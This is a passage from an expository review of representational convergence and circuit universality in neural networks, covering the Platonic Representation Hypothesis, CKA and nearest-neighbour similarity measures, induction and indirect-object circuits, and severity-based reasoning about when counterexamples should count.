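*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, data and even modalities (such as text and images) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the world that produces them is the real object.

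"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a single task. Larger networks are better able to find the best representation. Networks also favour simple solutions, and larger networks favour them more strongly.

They also prove convergence for an idealised world, a sequence of events in which each event produces exactly one image and exactly one caption. A contrastive network learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. If the world is smooth enough, the best such network gives observations *a* and *b* vectors whose dot product is

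log[P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))] + a constant.

If *a* and *b* occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the first term is log 4, or about 1.39. Because images and captions correspond one to one, these probabilities are the same for both, so a vision network and a language network end up with the same table of similarities.

Real captions leave things out, so the evidence has to come from real networks. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of a set of 19 tasks arranged photographs more similarly to one another. They then gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, and compared the arrangements. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement resembled those of the vision models. But the similarity reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they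 left open whether this was strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

It is hard to say what would refute the hypothesis. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) treats it as a claim about every method of learning representations, which a single exception would contradict. Huh and colleagues more cautiously exempt systems built for one narrow purpose, and suggest that when two modalities carry different information, alignment will rise only to a limit set by the information they share. They give no value for this limit and no rate of convergence, so only the trend is testable. Better models should be more alike until they reach the limit.

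### Two measures of similarity

Suppose two networks each represent six pictures by a single number:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

For each input, mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) finds the *k* closest inputs in each network and calculates the proportion that the two networks share, then averages this over all inputs. With *k* = 1, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog in both networks, the car's is the bus and the apple's is the pear, so the score is 1.

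Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs. It subtracts each network's average activation, computes the dot product of every pair of inputs, and compares the resulting tables *K* and *L*:

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²).

When each input has only one number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two rows, which is 0.25 here. CKA is low because one network puts vehicles farther from animals than it puts fruit, and the other does the reverse. mKNN cannot detect this difference at *k* = 1.

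Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found "a very weak trend". They then chose mKNN with *k* = 10, arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Changing the measure after a disappointing result made the test less severe, though they reported the change and gave results for several other measures.

### Why unrelated networks can look alike

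A raw CKA score is hard to interpret because even unrelated representations can score above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why these scores can be higher for larger networks.

One factor that can raise similarity scores is width, the number of dimensions in the activation vectors. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each network's table of similarities between inputs has large numbers on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small ones elsewhere. Two such tables resemble each other whatever the inputs were. For *n* inputs and purely random vectors with *d* dimensions, CKA is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.2 for 256 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,096. Real activations vary along fewer effective dimensions, which lowers this baseline,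 but it still tends to rise with width.

The other is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should correspond, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. The highest of 100 independent random scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but deeper networks still have more pairs to compare and therefore more chances of a high score.

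mKNN is much less vulnerable. Two unrelated networks share on average *k*/(*n* − 1) of their neighbours, which is 0.0098 for *k* = 10 and 1,024 inputs, however wide they are.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions:

1. Score every pair of layers with the true captions and keep the highest score, *T*.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer, and find the highest score again.
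3. Repeat this several hundred times.
4. Pool the shuffled scores with *T* and take as the threshold τ the score that 95% of the pool does not exceed.
5. Report (*T* − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if *T* is below τ.

Suppose a small language model scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a large one scores 0.68 with a threshold of 0.60. Both have a calibrated score of 0.2, so the apparent gain from size disappears. Shuffling shows what the networks would score if the images and captions were unrelated. Finding out what untrained networks would score on the true pairs requires a separate control.

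They applied the method to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same Wikipedia captions. The table gives the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models. (They calculated the Procrustes figures, which compare two arrangements after the best rotation, on a subset of 48 pairs.)

| Measure | Before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
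| CKA with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in the global measures shrank or vanished, but the trend in shared neighbours hardly changed. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to very short distances showed no significant alignment for most pairs. Different models seem to place the same inputs near each other, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging to "shared local neighborhood relationships".

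By Mayo's criterion, observing an upward trend in raw CKA was not a severe test of convergence. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so the trend was likely even if they were not converging. This objection does not apply to the mKNN scores, which were the main evidence for the original hypothesis. They reach 0.16 while their baseline stays near 0.01, and their trend remains after calibration.

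All 204 pairs were also significantly more similar than shuffled pairs, by both CKA and mKNN. Most had a p-value of about 0.002, so the claim that the two arrangements are related passes with a severity of roughly 0.998. Convergence on one representation is a much stronger claim. Identical representations would have an mKNN score of 1, while two models with a score of 0.16 share fewer than two in ten of their nearest neighbours.

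### Structure without distances

Comparing CKA with mKNN mixes two differences. CKA is global and uses the numerical values of distances or similarities, while mKNN is local and depends only on which inputs are neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two differences by adding a global measure that ignores distances.

They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the inputs with the smallest total length. In the six-picture example, network A's tree links cat–dog, dog–car, car–bus, bus–apple and apple–pear. Network B's tree links cat–dog, dog–apple, apple–pear, pear–car and car–bus. The trees share three of their five links, so the score is 0.6.

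On the same 204 pairs, tree overlap generally rose with model size even after calibration, much as mKNN did. You et al. then required distances to match as well. They weighted each shared link by exp(−|log *r*|/τ), where *r* is the ratio of the link's lengths in the two networks after rescaling, and τ (unrelated to the threshold above) sets the tolerance. A link that is 10% longer in one network gets a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1 and 0.39 at τ = 0.1.

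At τ = 0.1, the local measure kept 39% of its original value and the global one 35%. At τ = 0.01, both kept about 6%. Some decline is automatic, because a stricter rule can only lower the score. The trend with model size also flattened for both measures, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that networks converge in local and global relational structure, but much less in geometry.

The global half of this conclusion is shaky. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the six-picture example, the trees share the three nearest-neighbour links but none of the larger-scale ones. On real vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links, so the correlation of 0.968 that You and colleagues found between tree overlap and mKNN is unsurprising.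 The remaining links matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched more often in larger models.

### A partial defence of global convergence

Shi and colleagues also argue that calibration may have removed a real trend in CKA. Suppose a middle layer of a language model scores 0.40 against a vision model and would score 0.10 by chance, while the last layer scores 0.38 and would score 0.35 by chance. Calibrating the middle layer alone gives (0.40 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.33. But calibrating the maximum over layers raises the threshold to at least about 0.35, because the last layer reaches that score with shuffled captions. The calibrated score is then at most about 0.08, even though the middle layer's agreement was genuine.

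They measured the trend with size in four families of language models:

| Family | CKA trend, raw | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

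That seems right, though the defence has gaps. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. For LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum reversed the trend, which Shi and colleagues had predicted would not happen. Their results for the corrected version of CKA also conflict with those of Gröger and colleagues. Calibration should barely affect this version, because its chance baseline is zero, and in the four families the trend moved by at most 0.06. Gröger and colleagues saw the trend fall from 0.65 to −0.01. They pooled different families instead of examining each separately, but it isn't obvious that this explains so large a difference.

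Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before measuring distances, because transformers tend to have a few very large ones. Without clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer reversed for both CKA (from 0.70 to −1.00) and mKNN (from 0.84 to −0.92). Clipping is reasonable, but the convergence of neighbours depends on it in at least this case.

### How local the neighbourhoods are

With only 1,024 images, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may not be very near. A photograph of a particular car may have any other vehicle as a neighbour because the set contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the set from which neighbours could come. For one vision model and one language model, mKNN with *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million, which means they shared less than one neighbour in a hundred. The lower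 score is still more than ten thousand times the score expected by chance. When *k* grew in proportion to the set, the score stayed stable.

Shi and colleagues reply that keeping *k* at 10 in a larger set means comparing the models at a finer scale, so a fall in the score doesn't contradict agreement at the original scale. Their own measurements suggest that the fall is still informative, because models of the same kind can agree at the finer scale, while vision and language models mostly do not. As they increased the set from 256 images to 16,384, the median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Scores between pairs of vision models declined much more slowly, and those between Pythia language models trained from different seeds hardly declined at all.

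Koepke and colleagues also report that the trend weakens. With a million candidates, stronger language models had much less of an advantage, and even in the original set-up the rise in alignment levelled off for recent models. This comes closest to a failed prediction of the Platonic hypothesis. A defender can answer that alignment has reached the cap set by the information that images and captions share, which is testable because more detailed captions should raise the cap. Huh and colleagues had found that longer captions increased alignment, but Koepke and colleagues found that richer captions did not produce fine-grained agreement.

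### Retreat or refinement

Gröger and colleagues say that their hypothesis refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it. If two networks agreed on every distance, they would also agree on every neighbour, so the Platonic endpoint implies the Aristotelian one. (The implication does not extend to the trends, because two networks could come to agree on broad categories without sharing more close neighbours.) The new hypothesis is therefore weaker and harder to refute. It also fits results that Gröger and colleagues already had, but under Lakatos's rule that does not count as support.

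The best argument that this was ordinary refinement is that the evidence for the local version was there from the start. In 2024, Huh and colleagues published a plot in which the trend became clearer as neighbourhoods shrank and was least conclusive for CKA, so nobody invented shared neighbours to rescue the hypothesis from calibration. The critics also found a hidden assumption, that similarity scores from models of different sizes are comparable, and showed that it was false using artificial data with no shared structure. This resembles lemma-incorporation more than monster-barring. It gave researchers a correction they can apply to other claims, and replaced the vague word "representation" with a count of shared neighbours.

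Whether the change is progressive depends on what the narrower hypothesis has predicted since. Gröger et al. extended it to video and text, where shared neighbours increased with the size of the language model, but the increase was clear only for the two larger video models. Their explanation, that weak video models limit alignment, is plausible but came after the result. You et al. confirmed that neighbours match better than distances, using mostly the same captions and models.

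The enlarged image sets were a riskier test. If "local" means the closest inputs available, the hypothesis should have held up as closer ones became available, and between images and text it did not. The hypothesis is still consistent with the results if "local" means the nearest 1% of whatever set a researcher uses, but it then describes agreement about fairly broad categories. As stated, it does not specify the number of neighbours or the size of the set, so it does not yet give a prediction that could clearly fail.

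### Shared reality or shared authors

Even perfect convergence would not show what the networks had converged on. People chose which photographs to take and upload, and other people described them, so two networks trained on the results might agree because both had learned how people categorise the world. Huh and colleagues acknowledge two other reasons models might become more alike. Researchers often try to build systems that reason like humans, and they favour designs that suit the available hardware.

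The idealised proof does not answer this objection. It shows that networks recover the statistics of whatever common source produced their data, and it would hold equally well if that source were "things people photograph and write about". Huh and colleagues allow an event to be any variable that indexes observations, even one with no physical meaning.

Two philosophical papers make similar points. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align across modalities but objects that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem. A state that responds to dogs, and to foxes at dusk, might represent "dog" or "dog or fox at dusk", and correlations alone cannot determine which. Finding the same state in a second network does not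 help, because that state may be ambiguous in the same way.

One of the original experiments partly addresses this objection. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near one another in photographs, and separately by how language models represent the words for them. The two arrangements were roughly the same, and both resembled human colour perception. Nobody labelled the pixels, so language alone cannot explain the match. But people chose the photographs, and the language-model arrangement used only 20 colours.

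The two explanations predict different results for networks trained on images that nobody selected, such as footage from unattended cameras. If human selection produces the agreement, these networks should align less well with language models than equally capable networks trained on chosen photographs. If the structure of the world produces it, the difference should be much smaller.

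## Circuits said to be shared by language models

Other studies compare the circuits of language models directly, and much of this work concerns two circuits that researchers described in 2022. One continues sequences that occurred earlier in the text, and the other identifies who receives something in a sentence. Both consist mainly of attention heads, which move information between tokens in a transformer. At each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, and takes in information from each in proportion to its weight.

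### Induction heads

In "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the next token should be "ley", because "ley" followed "Durs" the first time. Two heads in different layers work this out:

1. At "ley", a previous-token head takes in the information that the token before it was "Durs".
2. At the second "Durs", an induction head looks for a position that came just after a "Durs". It finds "ley" and raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

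*In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) made induction heads well known, and its claims went well beyond a single model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) summarises the evidence from this and later work. Induction heads appear in models of various sizes, after similar amounts of training and at similar relative depths. They also always work with a previous-token head, but this is true by definition, so it can't count as evidence. Repeated sequences are common in text, and tracking them helps predict the next token, which Trott gives as a reason to expect induction heads in any language model. Researchers still disagree about how much the heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

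### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, and the task is known as indirect object identification (IOI). The circuit they proposed uses 26 of the model's 144 heads, and its main steps are:

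1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") use this information to steer the next group of heads away from John.
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, Mary, and raise its score.

The circuit also has negative name movers, which lower the scores of names, and backup name movers, which take over if researchers ablate the main ones.

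Wang and colleagues compared this circuit with a simpler one that lacked the backup and negative heads. The simpler circuit reproduced the model's average preference for the right name about as faithfully as the original. It did worse when they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, because its performance fell much further than the model's. So faithfulness alone was not a severe test of whether the circuit was complete.

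All this concerned one model. The evidence that other models solve the task in the same way came later.

### Testing a circuit within one model

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by replacing everything it treats as irrelevant. Suppose the explanation is that certain heads encode only which name occurs twice. A researcher can replace those heads' activations with activations from another sentence in which the same name occurs twice, even if the place and the object are different. If the model's performance falls, the heads were carrying something else that mattered. The test is harder to pass for explanations that treat more of the network as irrelevant. An explanation on which every detail matters always passes, because it leaves nothing to replace. Passing also does not rule out rival explanations, just as the coset account's predictions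 came true in networks without usable cosets.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals for circuits into statistical tests. Each has a null hypothesis, which the data may or may not lead researchers to reject:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit outperforms the full model on between 40% and 60% of inputs.
- **Independence.** Once researchers knock the circuit out, the performance of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's performance.
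- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit changes its performance more than removing at least 90% of randomly added connections would.

A circuit passes a test if the test does not reject the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two were synthetic, each made by compiling a known program into a transformer's weights. The other four include the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, and the greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

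| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (both) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The passes are weaker evidence than the failures, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a flaw. Treating a pass as proof that a circuit is ideal would repeat Ms. Rosy's mistake. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores the size of the difference. It would fail a circuit that scored a thousandth below the model on every input, and pass one that scored far above the model on half the inputs and far below it on the other half.

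The failures on minimality are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and about 50% of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

They also ran a more lenient test, in which the null hypothesis is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits on faithfulness. Here a circuit passes only if they can reject the null. With 100 random circuits, it has to beat at least 96, so a pass has a severity of about 0.98. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This is strong evidence that these two circuits are not arbitrary pieces of the network, but it is not evidence against a rival designed for the task, such as Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit.

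### Training and model size

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the same circuits in the Pythia models. Pythia's developers saved 154 versions of each model during training, so Tigges and colleagues could follow a circuit as it formed. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models improved on the indirect-object task.

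The heads doing a particular job changed as training continued. In Pythia-160m, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model performed about as well as before.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's preference for the right name depended on each step of the circuit. For the step from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, they divided the effect of ablating the S-inhibition heads by the effect of ablating every head that feeds into the name movers. They did this throughout training in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. The scores did not shift dramatically, even when individual heads changed function.

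These scores could have been low, so this was a real test. Tigges and colleagues had no model that solved the task differently, so it is less clear how high the scores would have been in such a model. They also measured only heads that had already passed a check for the expected behaviour, which favours the expected account.

The circuits differed between models. Pythia-160m did not use duplicate-token heads, but the larger models did. In GPT-2 small, heads that suppress repeated words lowered the score of the correct name, whereas in Pythia they helped by lowering the score of the wrong name. The same three steps recurred in somewhat different forms, which fits weak universality better than strong universality.

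The sample was also narrow. All the models share a design and a training text, and the task is simple enough for small models. Even if we treat the five sizes as independent draws and the detector as perfect, the claim that more than 80% of such models use this algorithm has a severity of only 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

### Inputs on which the circuit fails

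A circuit can match a model on average and still fail on particular inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which circuits do worst. They ran a circuit on one sentence while filling the rest of GPT-2 small with activations from another, a procedure called resample ablation, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. If the model is certain of an answer, a divergence of 0.6 means the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 55%, and 7 means about 0.1%.

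When the second sentence had the same place and object as the first, the average over a million pairs was 0.59, but the worst case reached 8.83. In one example, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. GPT-2 small correctly predicted Stephen as the recipient, while the circuit gave Jacob a much higher probability. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The greater-than circuit did much better, with a worst case of 0.60.

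They also let the place and object differ between the two sentences. On Wang and colleagues' account, this should have made little difference to how well the circuit worked, but the average divergence rose from 0.59 to 5.15. A defender can answer that the divergence covers every possible next word, whereas the circuit was meant to explain only the preference for one name over the other. In the worst of these cases, the circuit's top prediction was indeed usually "them", not a name. But that answer doesn't cover the necklace example, where the circuit predicted the wrong name.

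*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examines the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong, where agreement with the model is a much harder test for a circuit. In one of the paper's test sets, the model chose the wrong name in only 225 of 26,000 sentences, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time, whatever its mechanism.

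Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors when everything outside the circuit was set to its average activation. Three circuits found by automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of them. All four circuits reproduced at least 97.3% of the model's correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues then added 63 head-and-position pairs to Wang and colleagues' circuit. On the 26,000 sentences, which they had not used to choose the additions, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding random heads or biasing the output towards the wrong name helped less. The original circuit had therefore left out much of the computation that produces GPT-2 small's errors, although it showed how the model usually succeeds.

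### Many circuits in one network

Adding the missing heads assumes that there is one true circuit to complete. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. At least two algorithms do this:

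- (*A* or *B*) and not (*A* and *B*)
- (*A* and not *B*) or (*B* and not *A*)

An exhaustive search of the network found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every input when run alone. Interpreting each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate yielded an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

Next, they started from the two algorithms and looked for places in the network that could carry out each step. A match was perfect if copying activations from one input to another always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms, so by this criterion the same network computes XOR in two incompatible ways.

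As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but usually left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Many of these circuits may be near-duplicates that differ by an unimportant connection, so the totals may overstate how many distinct circuits there are. The two XOR algorithms, however, are substantially different. Choosing the smallest circuit can still leave more than one explanation, because several can be equally simple.

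Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a milder version of the problem in language models. The models had to copy a token from an earlier sequence. For example, after A B C D and some unrelated tokens, a model given A B C should predict D. The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the training text, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They then extracted circuits from five Pythia models with ACDC, a program that deletes each connection whose removal hardly changes the output. Three extractions for each model and condition gave 75 circuits.

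In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits extracted from the same band using fresh samples of tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections found in both by the number found in either. Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, while circuits from the same band had an overlap of only 0.385. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.385 share about 56% of their connections.

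These differences hardly affected what the circuits did. A circuit worked about as well on tokens sampled for another extraction as on its own, with a ratio of accuracies between 0.990 and 1.017. Bayat Makou and colleagues also started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81–97% of the gain on that band. Heads with the attention pattern of an induction head were concentrated in the common part, which contained all 25 of them in Pythia-1.4b. The circuits differed mostly in the surrounding connections, which can apparently replace one another.

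Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the method could detect a real difference by training small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue required copying from the prompt, and another required answering from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components in six networks, and the method detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.211, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The claim that the method would detect such differences in more than 60% of similar networks has a severity of 1 − 0.6⁶ = 0.95. The method might still miss differences subtler than the one between copying and memorising.

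### What a match between models is worth

Suppose a researcher finds a copying circuit in Pythia-1.4b and another in a second model, pairs up the models' heads, and measures an overlap of 0.37 between the circuits. Two searches of Pythia-1.4b alone differ almost as much, so this overlap is not by itself a counterexample to universality. As with sparse autoencoders, researchers need to know the match rate within one network before they can interpret a mismatch between two.

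Finding similar circuits in two networks can also mislead. Suppose each network contains circuits of kinds A and B, and both kinds pass the usual tests. Someone who has read about A in the first network will look for A in the second, find it and report that the networks share a circuit. Someone who started with B would report the same about B. The search for A would have succeeded even if the second network relied mainly on B, so it is not a severe test of the claim that both networks rely on A. Automated searches don't entirely avoid this problem, because a program biased toward certain connections may select them in every network it examines.

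Whether two circuits match also depends on how finely researchers compare them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that in Pythia-1.4b, the connections common to all five conditions reached only about 0.12 accuracy by themselves. When they kept every outgoing connection from the same components, accuracy rose by 0.85. Two circuits with the same heads may therefore have quite different connections, and most comparisons between models, including the one by Tigges and colleagues, compare heads.

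Within one model, Bayat Makou and colleagues could settle whether two conditions share a circuit by running one condition's circuit on the other's inputs. Nobody can run GPT-2's circuit inside Pythia in the same way, because the heads of one model don't come matched to the heads of the other. Researchers first have to decide what counts as the same head in both models.

### Five kinds of sameness

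Trott distinguishes five respects in which components of two models can correspond:

- **Functional:** they do the same job.
- **Developmental:** they appear at the same point in training.
- **Positional:** they occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configurational:** they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

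A universality claim, which says that different models share a circuit, can be true in one respect and false in another. The name mover heads that Tigges and colleagues studied do the same job and develop similarly across the Pythia models, but which heads do that job changes during training even within one model. Trott treats having the same function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, with similarity in other respects adding confidence. Considering more respects also gives a defender of the claim more ways to find a match, so researchers should also specify in advance which respects count.

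Trott tried the scheme on previous-token heads, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At 16 points in training, Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through each model and measured the average share of each head's attention that went to the preceding token. In a five-token sentence, the first token has no preceding token, so a head whose shares for the other four are 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9 scores 0.9.

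The highest score in each model rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Trott concludes that the timing of these heads is systematic but their position is not.

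The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that start low and rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. The shared timing is better evidence, since the rise could have come at very different times in different seeds. If all nine seeds of a given size produced such a head, the claim that more than 80% of seeds produce one has a severity of 1 − 0.8⁹ = 0.87.

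Larger models also had higher peaks, but this may be partly because the maximum was taken over more heads (384 in Pythia-410m and 48 in Pythia-70m). The same problem inflates CKA scores for deeper networks.

As Trott acknowledges, the study measured where heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. A head can attend to the preceding token without affecting those predictions. To test whether the seeds also share the circuit, a researcher could ablate the strongest previous-token heads in each of the 36 models and check whether the induction heads stop attending to the right token.

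## When a counterexample should count

In each of the six bodies of work described so far, a result seemed to contradict a claim, and researchers had to decide whether to give up the hypothesis, blame the instrument that produced the result, or change the definition of what counts as the same.

| Case | Claim | Apparent counterexample | What researchers blamed | Did anyone test the repair independently? | Verdict |
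|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | Good interpretability scores reveal what a network learned | Random networks score about as well | Instrument | Partly: another measure separated trained from random models | Counts against the scores, not against learned features |
| Group multiplication | Similar networks learn the same representations | Different seeds learned different ones | Hypothesis | Yes for single neurons; a shared algorithm fit only 55 of 100 networks | Counts against strong universality |
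| Clock and Pizza | Networks learn one algorithm for modular addition | Some learn a Pizza instead of a Clock | Instrument and definition | Yes for the disc in published networks; no for "or linear projections" | Weakened for transformers; concatenating networks still count |
| Features across runs | Separately trained models share features and circuits | Dictionaries, weights and ablation effects fail to match | Instrument and definition | Yes for the unreliability of SAEs; rotation has passed only an easy test | Dictionary mismatches count for little; ablation mismatches count for more |
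| Platonic hypothesis | Better models converge on one representation | The trend in CKA shrank or vanished after calibration | Instrument, then definition | Partly: shared neighbours held up in some tests and not in larger image sets | Global convergence is open; fine-grained agreement between images and text fails |
| Language-model circuits | Models share a circuit for a task | Searches return circuits that overlap little | Instrument and definition | Yes within one model; no between models | Does not count within one model; undecided between models |

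Only in the group-multiplication case did researchers respond by giving up the hypothesis itself. This is not suspicious in itself, because several of the instruments really were unreliable. But Duhem's problem means that logic would have allowed these responses even if the instruments had been perfect. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, argues that an account of evidence must therefore show when there are good grounds for placing the blame in one place and not another. For universality claims, four rules seem reasonable:

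1. A counterexample counts in proportion to how severely researchers have tested the detector on networks whose mechanism they know.
2. Anyone who blames an auxiliary assumption needs a separate test that could have cleared it.
3. A new definition of sameness has to add a prediction, and it has to be able to find some networks different.
4. Confirmations have to meet the same standard as counterexamples.

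### How much a failed search counts

Suppose the claim is that every network of some kind learns mechanism M. Researchers tested their detector on networks built to contain M, and it missed M in 5% of them. Assume it never gives false positives. They now use it to search 100 new networks for M.

If the claim is true and all 100 networks have M, a detector that misses M 5% of the time should produce about 5 apparent counterexamples, and it would produce 10 or more in only about 3% of such experiments. Five negatives are therefore no reason to doubt the claim. Thirty are a reason to doubt it, because a true claim would produce that many less than once in a million billion experiments. The best estimate would then be that 74 of the networks have M, so that 4 of the 30 negatives are detector misses and 26 are real counterexamples.

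This reasoning depends on how precisely the researchers know the 5% miss rate. One miss in 20 networks known to have M gives 5%, and so do 10 misses in 200. But one miss in 20 leaves open a miss rate as high as 22% (at a severity of 0.95), and at that rate the detector would return 30 or more negatives about 3% of the time even if every network had M. Ten misses in 200 rule out anything above about 8%, which makes 30 negatives practically impossible if the claim is true. The 30 counterexamples count for more in the second case because the detector has been tested more severely.

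If nobody has tested the detector on known networks, 30 negatives could just mean that it misses M 30% of the time. Some real detectors miss far more. On artificial data with known directions, most of the SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered fewer than one direction in ten, so such an SAE's failure to find a feature is very weak evidence that the feature is missing.

The calculation also assumes that the detector's misses are independent. Suppose all 30 negatives came from networks trained with a high learning rate. The detector might miss M in every such network, and testing it on networks trained at a low rate would not reveal this. The researchers would also need to test it on networks built to have M and trained at the high rate.

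### Claims about all, most or some models

The same results can refute one universality claim and support another. The table gives the severity with which four claims pass when tested with the detector that misses 5% of true cases and has no false positives.

| Claim about networks of this kind | 5 negatives in 100 | 30 negatives in 100 |
|---|---|---|
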